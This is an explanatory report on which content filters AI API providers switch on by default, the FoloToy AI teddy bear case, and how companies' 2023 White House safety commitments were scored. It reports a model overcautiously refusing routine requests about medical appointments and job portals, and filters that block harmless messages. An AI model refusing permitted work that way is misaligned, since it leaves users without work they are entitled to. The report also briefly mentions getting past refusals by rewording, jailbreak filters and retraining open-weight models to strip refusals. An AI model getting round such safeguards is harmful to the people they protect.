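# Pressing AI developers and API providers for default safeguards: what voluntary commitments have and have not delivered

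## What a default safeguard is, and how to tell whether a promise was kept

Most people who use a generative AI model reach it through someone else's product, such as a homework app, a shop's chat window or a talking toy. The firm that builds the product, the deployer, usually did not train the model inside it. It either downloaded the model or pays an API provider, a company that lets other firms' software call a model over the internet. The API provider may be the model developer, the company that trained the model (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral), or a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon that sells access to other companies' models.

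A default safeguard is a protection that applies unless someone turns it off or loosens it. Because many products run on a few companies' models, a protection that those companies leave on can protect people even if the maker of their app never thought about it. Governments, campaign groups, researchers, users and the companies' own staff have therefore pressed developers and API providers to adopt such safeguards and keep them. They tend to get a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires and no penalty backs. The value of such a promise depends a good deal on where the safeguard operates and who can remove it.

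### One request, and five places where a safeguard can sit

The Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold Kumma, a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, for $99. In November 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, reported that the bear had told its testers how to find and light matches and talked with them in depth about sex, according to NPR (2025). The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. So a child's question went from the toy to FoloToy, the deployer, and then to OpenAI, which was both the API provider and the model developer.

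In a typical toy of this kind, the deployer's software turns speech into text, adds standing instructions (be a friendly bear, keep answers short) and sends both to the API. The provider may run a content filter, a separate classifier that can check and block prompts before they reach the model and answers before they are sent back. The deployer's software can also check the answer before the toy speaks it. Safeguards can be added at several of these steps, as well as in the sign-up process and the contract.

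The earliest safeguard is added in training, when the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests. These refusals remain in every product built on the model, and no setting in a deployer's account removes them, though a user can sometimes get past them by rewording a request. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the major exception. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot restore them.

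API providers own their content filters and decide how much control to give deployers. Google, for example, lets deployers turn off some of its filters in their own code. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can loosen the main filters freely but need the company's approval to turn them off.

An account check is whatever the provider asks or verifies before it grants access. Only the provider can waive it, but a deployer can lie or sign up again under another name. The provider may also check almost nothing. PIRG tried the sign-up process at five companies in 2026. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and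 whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a mock AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

Whoever runs the finished product controls its settings, such as age limits. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, but Landymore notes that those limits do not seem to apply when another firm builds on the same models. Under OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, developers who serve minors should add further safeguards. Sometimes the customer controls a setting. In *INFO*, the technology blogger kurtsh (2026) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that lets a customer's IT administrators adjust the protection against harmful content, because police, lawyers, social workers and medical staff have to read and write about such things.

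That leaves contract terms, above all the usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a model. Deployers cannot switch these terms off. Google reminds those who loosen its filters that they must still comply with its policy on prohibited uses. But the terms don't block anything by themselves. They give the provider grounds to act, but it must first learn of a breach and then decide to respond. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies after PIRG had published its findings, when the bear was already on sale.

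### Why campaigners aim upstream

Some campaigners worried about AI toys have written to the toymakers. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter asking the chief executives of six toy firms to publish what they would tell two US senators about their safeguards. The letter reaches only those six firms, and each implements safeguards in its own way. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media for families, found that every AI toy it tested had guardrails around sensitive topics, but 27% of the toys' outputs were still inappropriate for children. PIRG, quoted in FlowingData (2025), wrote that toymakers' guardrails varied in effectiveness and at times broke down entirely.

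RJ Cross, a co-author of PIRG's 2026 report, argues for pressing AI providers by pointing to an inconsistency. She told Landymore that the AI companies have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet they let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. OpenAI answered that every developer must follow its policies on minors, that it takes action against violators and that it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors. The two sides mostly disagree about who has to check first. OpenAI has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe, while Cross wants the provider to at least keep a list of everyone who says they are building for children.

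Privacy campaigners had faced the same choice with Facebook's software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers build into their apps and that sent data to Facebook automatically. Privacy International's *Guess what?* describes both approaches. The group wrote to the makers of every app it had found still sending too much data, and Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, promised to remove the component responsible. The group also urged Facebook to change the default, which would have fixed the problem in every app whose developers had never changed the setting.

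Pressing AI developers and API providers for default safeguards depends on deployers leaving those defaults alone, and there is very little direct evidence on whether they do. No published study appears to count how many firms tighten, loosen or ignore the filters on the models they rent.

The closest evidence comes from that same Facebook kit. *Privacy Settings of Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps* (Rodriguez, Calandrino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 6,000 popular Android apps by reading their configuration files and by running them on phones to query the settings. The core Facebook kit was in 1,693 of the apps. It starts collecting data as soon as a user opens the app, unless the app maker prevents this, and 88.54% of these apps left this default unchanged. Only 6.79% had turned off collection of the advertising ID, a code that lets companies track a person from app to app.

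Not all of this is inertia. Of the 1,082 apps that specified a value for the advertising-ID setting, 958 specified the default. Their developers may have decided to keep it or simply copied sample code. The kit also had an option to limit how Facebook used the data, but Meta's official documentation did not discuss it, and no app used it. Developers seem most likely to keep a default when they don't know they can change it.

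The comparison with AI is loose, and in one respect it probably makes the upstream strategy look more effective than it would be. Facebook's defaults favoured data collection, which supports advertising, and many app makers earn their money from advertising, so they had no reason to look for the setting that turned collection off. AI deployers do have a reason to turn off a content filter that blocks harmless answers, because it irritates paying customers. But every app in the study had more than a million downloads, and small deployers with no staff to spare for settings may be more likely to keep the provider's defaults. Apps with large audiences can also be careless. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found two apps that collected users' location through such kits without asking for consent, one with over 50 million downloads and the other with over 10 million,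 according to TechRadar's *Are your Android apps secretly sharing your location with advertisers?*.

A default safeguard does much less against a deployer who wants it gone. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the toymaker moved Kumma to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, after OpenAI suspended FoloToy. FoloToy later claimed to offer an OpenAI model again. OpenAI told PIRG that the ban still stood, and Landymore could not determine whether FoloToy was lying, had opened a new account or was running one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

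### Telling a promise from a protection

A default safeguard is a mechanism that already acts on requests, so an outsider can test it by sending one. Pledges and usage policies don't meet this definition, because they only describe what a company intends to do or what its customers may not do. OpenAI had a policy against using its services to endanger or sexualise minors when it suspended FoloToy for breaking the rules, but whatever filters were running had not stopped the conversations of FoloToy's toy bear.

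Some pledges are elaborate. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. It may include a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated level. These are still promises, and the same four questions apply to them as to a one-line statement in a press release:

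1. Did the company produce the document or measure it promised?
2. Is it working in the product that people use?
3. Did it last?
4. Would it have happened without the pressure?

Much outside grading only checks that a document exists, which takes little more than the company's website. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a company credit for each part of a promise that its own public documents showed it had kept. The paper acknowledges that this method can miss work a company did but didn't publish, and that it credits a constructive step even when the same company is doing something contradictory elsewhere. Any scorecard (a published ranking or grading of companies by an outside body against fixed criteria) has these weaknesses to the extent that its criteria rest on documents.

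Finding out whether a safeguard works requires testing. Sometimes the tester is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety practices, and sometimes it is a consumer group that buys access as an ordinary customer. Someone then has to repeat the test after the next model release or rewrite of the terms to see whether the safeguard has lasted.

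Whether pressure caused a company to adopt a safeguard is the hardest question to answer, because we can't observe what the company would have done without that pressure. The available evidence is indirect. Pressure is less likely to be the cause if the company announced the measure before anyone complained, if rivals under no pressure did the same, or if the measure helps sell the product. For example, all 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported their models' capabilities, as promised, but companies already have enough commercial reason to advertise what their models can do.

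An invented case shows how different questions about the same promise can have different answers. After a scandal, a developer called Tarn promises to publish a child-safety standard and build a filter to match. It publishes the standard on time, and someone who stopped checking then would record the promise as kept. But the filter runs only in Tarn's own chatbot, not in toys that call the model through the API. A year later, Tarn launches a new model without the filter. It then emerges that Tarn had planned both the standard and the filter before the scandal, because a large school customer had asked for them.

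Voluntary measures can be faster than legislation, since a company can change a default in days while a law may take years. Wang and colleagues add that they are flexible. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, aim at something other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach across countries whose laws differ. Legislators can then watch these trials and write into law what worked. But nobody penalises a company for breaking a voluntary promise, and often nobody monitors whether it keeps one. A company can therefore decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of the work, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify. Even a well-meaning company may fall short where a measure needs its suppliers and rivals to move at the same time. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action while it changes nothing,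 which is arguably worse than no promise if it persuades legislators that the problem is being dealt with. It is hard to tell from the record so far whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that many of the voluntary schemes and binding laws were so new that little evidence existed on the strengths and weaknesses of either.

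## What API providers switch on by default

Deployers who keep the default settings get quite different protection depending on the provider. Microsoft filters hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm text unless the customer changes the settings. Google offers similar filters but leaves them off by default for its current models. OpenAI and Anthropic check for a short list of severe dangers and leave broader filtering optional. Amazon and Mistral also expect deployers to set up broad filters themselves. The companies revise these settings often, so the dates below matter.

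### Google turned its filters off

The Gemini models come with adjustable filters, each covering one category of content. In October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety measures. A classifier rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the deployer chooses the rating at which blocking starts. "Block most" blocks text rated low or above, "Block some" starts at medium, and "Block few" blocks only text rated high. When a filter blocks something, the deployer's software receives an error instead of an answer.

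These ratings measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be rated higher than "The robot slashed me up," although many people would consider the second sentence more violent. A filter set to "Block few" can therefore block a mild insult rated high and allow much worse text rated medium. The version of Gemini that Google sells through its cloud business also scores severity, and it uses both scores by default.

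In July 2024, Google set the default to "Block some" in all four categories it then offered, so a deployer who changed no settings had a working filter on prompts and answers. By November 2025, Google had changed the default to "Block none" for its newer stable models and kept "Block some" for most others. By October 2026, the default was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* listed the same default in June 2026.

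"Block none" and "Off" both let everything through. On Google Cloud, "Block none" still gives the deployer safety scores to which it can apply its own rules, while "Off" returns no scores, so the deployer can't see what the filter would have flagged.

Google says the extra filters are off "due to the model's inherent safety", but gives no refusal rates or other measurements on the settings page to support this. Google Cloud describes Gemini models as designed to prioritise safety, but on the same page it repeats Google's warning about harmful responses and suggests configuring filters to reduce the risk. These statements are consistent, since a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still fail sometimes. But deployers who never read that suggestion are the ones most likely to need a filter.

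A deployer could easily have missed the change. The default depends on the model, so a firm that had left the setting blank could lose its filter by upgrading from an older Gemini model to a newer one, without touching any safety code. Google's documentation was also partly out of date, and anyone who relied on the old passages would have counted on a filter that wasn't running. The November 2025 page gave the new default in one paragraph, but another paragraph still described Gemini as blocking anything rated medium or higher. In June 2026, a code sample on Google Cloud's page still marked medium as the default.

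In 2024, Google told deployers to adjust the filter settings only if their application consistently required it, which discouraged them from loosening a working filter. The 2026 page gives nearly the same advice, but it now discourages deployers from turning on a filter that is off by default.

Deployers cannot turn off every safeguard. The Gemini API always blocks what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers child safety. On Google Cloud, fixed filters also block child sexual abuse material and some personal information.

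### Microsoft kept its filters on

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and many others through its cloud platform, Foundry. In June 2026, Microsoft still set its filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium by default, for both prompts and answers. The scale measures severity, and Microsoft publishes an example for each level. A message from a grieving person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice rates low, so it passes. An insult telling someone to kill themselves rates medium, so the filter blocks it. Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others.

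Customers can loosen these filters without Microsoft's approval, but they must still block the most severe content. They need approval even to have a filter label content without blocking it. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers" and said nobody could currently become one, so a start-up that signed up that month could not get the filters turned off. Microsoft still reserved the "off" setting for approved customers in June 2026. This approval rule probably protects more people than the medium threshold does, because it keeps some filtering in place even when the deployer finds the filters annoying.

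The rule has gaps, however. It doesn't cover the jailbreak filter, which is on by default but can be turned off by any customer. Microsoft says filtering isn't available for certain types of model on Foundry's pay-as-you-go endpoints. An answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, refers questions about screening for harmful content with Anthropic's Claude models to Anthropic's documentation. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag Claude customers' content for review by Anthropic's staff, even when Microsoft hosts the model.

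Agents are programs that let a model take actions with other software. A filter setting assigned to an agent completely replaces the setting on the model underneath. In Microsoft's example, a deployer gives the agent a violence filter for the user's messages and the final answer but none for its tools, so whatever the agent sends to those tools or gets back from them isn't scanned. The same page also reverses its threshold labels, calling the setting that blocks even low-severity content "least restrictive" and the one that blocks only the worst content "most restrictive". Someone building a children's app who trusted those labels would choose the loosest filter.

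Microsoft's default has become stricter in at least one respect. An early 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed the jailbreak filter and two filters for copyrighted text and code as off by default. By October 2024, Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* included all three in the standard set. For image generators, the direction of change is unclear. In June 2026, one Microsoft page listed a looser threshold than Microsoft had in May, while another kept the May threshold.

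The companies' documentation is weak evidence of whether pressure contributed to these changes. Google credits its models, and Microsoft gives no reason on its settings pages, but a company has little reason to credit its critics in a technical manual. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to want some filters on. In certain cases, customers must keep them on to stay covered by its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, which gives deployers a reason to keep those filters on too.

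### Narrow checks that stay on, broad filters that deployers must add

A deployer who buys a GPT model directly from OpenAI doesn't get the broad filters that Microsoft puts around OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* (the September 2026 version) recommends the free Moderation API, which classifies text as potentially harmful. The deployer can send text to it separately or request moderation scores along with the model's answer. Either way, the deployer has to request the check and write the code that decides what to do with a bad score.

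OpenAI applies some checks itself. Its *Safety checks* explained in June 2026 that the company had been sorting requests by risk since GPT-5. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. It may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. These restrictions focus on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI has separate checks for hacking, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

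OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, so this protection is off by default. The identifier is a scrambled code that stands for one end user without revealing who the person is. It lets OpenAI block one abusive user without cutting off the rest of the app. Deployers have a good reason to use it, because OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation's access over suspicious hacking activity if it can't tell the users apart.

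OpenAI's guidance on apps for minors also relies on the deployer to protect users. OpenAI expects deployers to take "reasonable steps", which may include age-appropriate filters, a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age checks where appropriate. It also advises them to use its newest flagship models, which have the latest protections, and reserves the right to audit customers. The guidance does not commit OpenAI to switching on a stricter filter when a customer is building for children.

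Anthropic also turns on narrow protection by default and leaves broader protection optional. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* (March 2026) describes classifiers that check both prompts and answers, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vetted researchers can apply for an exemption. A wider set of filters for harmful prompts is also free, but *API Safeguards Tools* (September 2026) tells customers to contact Anthropic to have it enabled. That takes more effort than changing a setting, and few careless deployers are likely to do it. Sending user identifiers to Anthropic is also optional.

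Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, with strengths that the customer can set. Bedrock doesn't apply these filters by default, according to haitmg.pl, the website of a tool that audits cloud accounts. The site also says that some teams put off filtering until after launch, or skip it entirely because they find the number of options overwhelming. Its account of how deployers behave needs some caution, because it is promoting a tool that finds this problem. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* describes a feature that lets a company set its own default by making guardrails mandatory for every request its staff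 or software sends.

Bedrock's built-in checks mostly look for abuse after the answer has gone out. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers that run without human review and a block on apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers upload. According to the European edition of October 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. Keeping traffic can help AWS catch a persistent abuser, but by then a child may already have heard the answer.

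Mistral's filters are off by default. In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* told deployers to declare guardrails in their requests. These guardrails check only the prompt, so they won't stop a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. To catch such an answer, the deployer would have to send it to Mistral's separate moderation service. An older option, also off by default, placed a short instruction to avoid harmful content in front of the user's message. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* had marked this option as deprecated by July 2026.

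The table leaves out the refusals that developers train into their models, which apply at every provider.

| Provider and date of documentation | Acts if the deployer does nothing | Deployer must add | Who can remove the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2026 | Fixed blocks on core harms, such as endangering children | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content, and jailbreaks | Nobody |
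| Microsoft, December 2025 to June 2026 | Medium filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm; jailbreak and copyright filters | Filters for personal data and for malicious instructions hidden in documents | Approved customers for the four main filters; anyone for the jailbreak filter |
| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | Checks focused on biology, chemistry and hacking | Moderation API, user identifiers | Life scientists can apply for less restricted access |
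| Anthropic, March to September 2026 | Filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Sonnet 4.5) | Broader safety filters, user identifiers | Vetted users |
| AWS (Bedrock), June to October 2026 | Abuse detection, including for child sexual abuse images | Guardrails | Some customers can have AWS stop keeping their traffic |
| Mistral AI, August 2026 | No content filter listed | Guardrails on prompts, moderation of answers | Not applicable |

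### The same request at three providers

The developer of a hypothetical homework app called Pondle copies the sample code, changes no safety settings and sends no user identifiers. A pupil asks the app to write a message telling a classmate that she is worthless and should kill herself.

If Pondle runs on Gemini through Google's API, the adjustable filters are off. Google's fixed child safety protection might block the request, but the settings page doesn't define that protection's limits. If it doesn't block the request, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal, which is very likely for a request this blunt.

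If Pondle buys a GPT model from OpenAI, the result also depends mainly on the model. The developer never called the Moderation API, and the checks for biology, chemistry and hacking don't cover bullying. OpenAI has said it runs classifiers to help protect minors, so it might notice the request later, but without an identifier it would struggle to tell which of Pondle's users had sent it.

If Pondle buys a GPT model from Microsoft, a filter checks the request before it reaches the model. The wording is close to Microsoft's example of medium-severity content on self-harm, so the filter should block it and return an error. If the filter missed the request and the model complied, it would also check the answer.

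So the pupil probably gets no message from any of the three. Suppose the pupil then asks for realistic dialogue for a school play in which one girl torments another. A model is more likely to comply with that request. At Google and OpenAI, the dialogue would probably go straight to the app. At Microsoft, the answer filter could still block it, but might not, because Microsoft's scale gives some fictional material a lower rating. If the user is a drama teacher writing a play against bullying, blocking the dialogue would be a mistake.

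Which provider has the safer defaults depends partly on the type of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a check aimed at requests for help with chemical weapons, while Google's settings page is unclear about whether its fixed protections cover them.

### Does a better-trained model still need a filter?

Google's reason for turning its filters off is worth taking seriously, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an app handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the model wrongly answers 5% of those, giving 50 harmful answers. A filter that catches 70% of them stops 35. If it also blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, that is about 5,000 requests, or roughly 143 for every harmful answer it stops.

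If better training cuts the model's failure rate from 5% to 1%, the same filter stops only 7 harmful answers but still ruins about 5,000 harmless requests, or more than 700 for each harmful answer stopped. As models improve, the filter stops fewer harmful answers while ruining just as many harmless requests, so at some point a provider could reasonably decide not to have it on by default.

The 70% is the shakiest number here. The filter's value depends on how well it catches the harmful answers that the model failed to refuse, and these are likely to be the trickier ones. The filter adds little if the user's rewording gets past both it and the model, but it may add a lot if it checks the finished answer and ignores the framing. Measuring its effect requires running the same requests with the filter on and off, and counting harmful answers and wrongly blocked requests in both cases. Mistral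 reported no such comparison for its old safety prompt. Its models declined every adversarial prompt in its set with the safety prompt on, but it gave no figure for when it was off, so the result doesn't show how much the safety prompt helped.

The calculation also treats every harmful answer as equally bad. Blocking seven hundred requests would be absurd if it stopped one rude joke, but easily justified if it stopped usable instructions for a nerve agent. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to reason this way, since both added filters for the most dangerous subjects as their models improved. Anthropic says that more capable models need stronger protections against misuse. Google draws nearly the opposite lesson from its models' progress, though about more ordinary harms. The two positions are compatible if better training makes failures rarer while greater capability makes the worst ones more dangerous.

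An average failure rate can also hide the apps where failures matter most. A rate that is acceptable in a coding assistant may be too high for a talking toy like FoloToy's bear. A provider could set stricter defaults for children's products, but it would first have to ask customers what they are building, which most of the companies PIRG tried did not do.

Deployers have legitimate complaints about false positives. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the default filters can block legitimate messages, especially those containing personal information. Anthropic admits that its weapons filter sometimes blocks harmless requests, and that encoded data and git commit hashes (the strings of characters that identify versions of a program) can trigger it. Programmers use both all the time. Anthropic suggests that deployers automatically retry blocked requests with the older Sonnet 4, which has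 different safety measures.

In the most troubling case, a default safeguard got in the way of a better one. A deployer's agent was apparently supposed to recognise messages about self-harm and trigger a special tool in response. Judging by the reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), which suggested ways to design around the platform's filter, the filter could block the conversation before the agent did this.

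However, some users blame content filters for refusals that seem to come from the model's training. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that a model kept refusing requests about booking medical appointments and using a job portal, even after he had set the violence and self-harm filters to their loosest level. Microsoft's filters normally return an error code or a flag, whereas he was getting a polite apology in the model's own words. That suggests, but does not prove, that the refusals came from the model's training. If so, turning the filters off would not have helped, and a provider that relies entirely on training will still get complaints about over-blocking.

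These posts don't show how often filters go wrong, because people write to a support forum when something breaks, not when a filter works. They do show why deployers loosen filters. An unofficial guide for insurers, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, recommends the lowest blocking level for the harm categories and notes that this needs no approval. An insurer that follows this advice still keeps a filter against the most severe content, because of Microsoft's approval rule. Deployers who want more protection can also have problems. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, told one customer that a custom filter was working in the test window but not when an agent called the same model.

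Google could also have made "Block few" the default, a setting between "Block some" and no blocking. It would have let most borderline text through but still blocked whatever the classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Campaigners could ask for this default without asking any company to train a new model, and an outsider could check it with a few test requests.

The best argument for keeping some filter on is that deployers notice excessive blocking more easily than they notice harmful output. When a filter blocks too much, customers complain, and the deployer can loosen it the same day. Without a filter, the deployer may not learn of harmful output until a parent or a journalist finds it. But a clumsy filter may irritate deployers so much that they switch it off altogether, where the provider lets them, and lose its protection against the worst content too.

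## Promises made to governments and how they were scored

The companies chose those filter settings themselves. Governments have mostly sought broader promises from AI companies, covering how the companies test their models, protect them from theft and report on them. The US government obtained the first large set of these promises in July 2023, and researchers have since had time to check what the companies did about them.

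### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. In shortened form, the companies promised the White House that they would:

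1. Test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders. This is called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, including by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
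5. Help users tell whether a sound or picture is AI-generated, for example with watermarks.
6. Report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to keep a content filter on in deployers' products. The fifth, on watermarking, comes closest to a default safeguard, because a watermark built into an image generator marks every picture unless someone removes it. The seventh mentions protecting children but specifies no measure for doing so.

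The commitments were also narrow in scope. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. On a literal reading, a company could sign either version without changing anything about the models it was already selling.

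The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments remained in place even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but no one had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. MIT Technology Review sent questions to the first seven signatories on the anniversary for its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), and all but Inflection answered. The magazine rated their work on testing "good" and wanted more on information sharing. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told the magazine that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

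### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues attempted a more systematic assessment. The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One of the four indicators for the seventh commitment was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

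Four researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 judgments. They used documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside tests. Two of them made every judgment independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

The researchers call that agreement substantial. But companies received about half the available points in the final scores, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the initial agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect consistency. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments and to companies documenting their work in different levels of detail.

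A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. OpenAI satisfied 25 (83.3%). It did not satisfy the indicators for detecting insider threats, reporting its models' limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Apple satisfied four (13.3%).

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
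| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.4%, Adobe 36.7% (probably a misprint for 50.0%), Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

The average score across all companies is about 53%, but the exact figure varies between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The version published in the AIES conference proceedings gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The abstract on the proceedings' website gives 52%, and the longer preprint gives 53%. The individual scores in the published version average 52.5%. Adobe's score seems to explain the gap between 52.5% and 53.3%. The paper prints it as 36.7% but places it between companies with 50.0% and 43.4%, in a list that otherwise runs from high to low. If Adobe scored 50.0%, the overall average is 53.3% and the September group's is 44.6%, as the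 results section reports.

The published version also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure can't be right. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn at most 48 points. Eleven companies earned none and the other five earned at most two each, so the total could not exceed 10 points, or 20.8%.

Either way, this commitment had the lowest average score. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second lowest, at 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. These low scores are surprising because a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. No company earned the point for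 helping citizens understand AI.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. These six and Inflection made up the first round of signatories, so it is hard to separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first signatories' business practices. That seems to me a plausible explanation for most of the gap, since the later group included companies that mostly don't develop models and had little reason to write about protecting model weights.

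### What the scores can't show

The study could credit only work that companies had made public, but only the sixth commitment promised public reporting, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret. The 11 companies that scored zero on model weight security may therefore have protected their models, but the public has no way to tell.

The scoring also rewards publication directly. The 30 indicators count equally, and seven belong to the commitment on public reporting, while only two belong to the one on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. A company that writes thorough documentation can therefore gain more from the public reporting commitment than from the commitments on model weights and outside reporting of flaws combined.

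Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, the highest of any commitment, largely because those that make no image or audio models earned the credit automatically. This can raise a low score considerably. For example, a company with no such models that satisfied 11 of the 30 indicators would score 36.7%, but without the four watermarking indicators it would have satisfied seven of 26, or 27%. The eight companies that do make image or audio models still averaged 83.9% on watermarking, and Apple was the only one of them to score zero.

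Some indicators are so broad that earning the point is weak evidence that a company has reduced the risk. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues awarded the point even though, as they note, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, had already told MIT Technology Review that he wanted companies working with Thorn to show how their measures reduced the risk.

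Scores based on company documents can miss problems that journalists report. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company rushed its GPT-4o tests into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. OpenAI still earned all three red-teaming points because its published account showed internal and external testing that covered the promised risks. The whistleblower's account and the score can both be correct, since the indicators measure whether a company tested, not whether it gave the testers enough time.

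The two sources seem to disagree about OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including AI systems in its programme. OpenAI may have changed the programme before the end of the year, or the study may have accepted narrower coverage. Stein-Perlman said the promise was so vague that a programme could exclude many problems with a company's models and still arguably comply. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the commitment while excluding jailbreaks.

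Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying. Neither company got the point for testing all the promised risks, so the two accounts agree here, and the document-based score did reflect a gap in practice.

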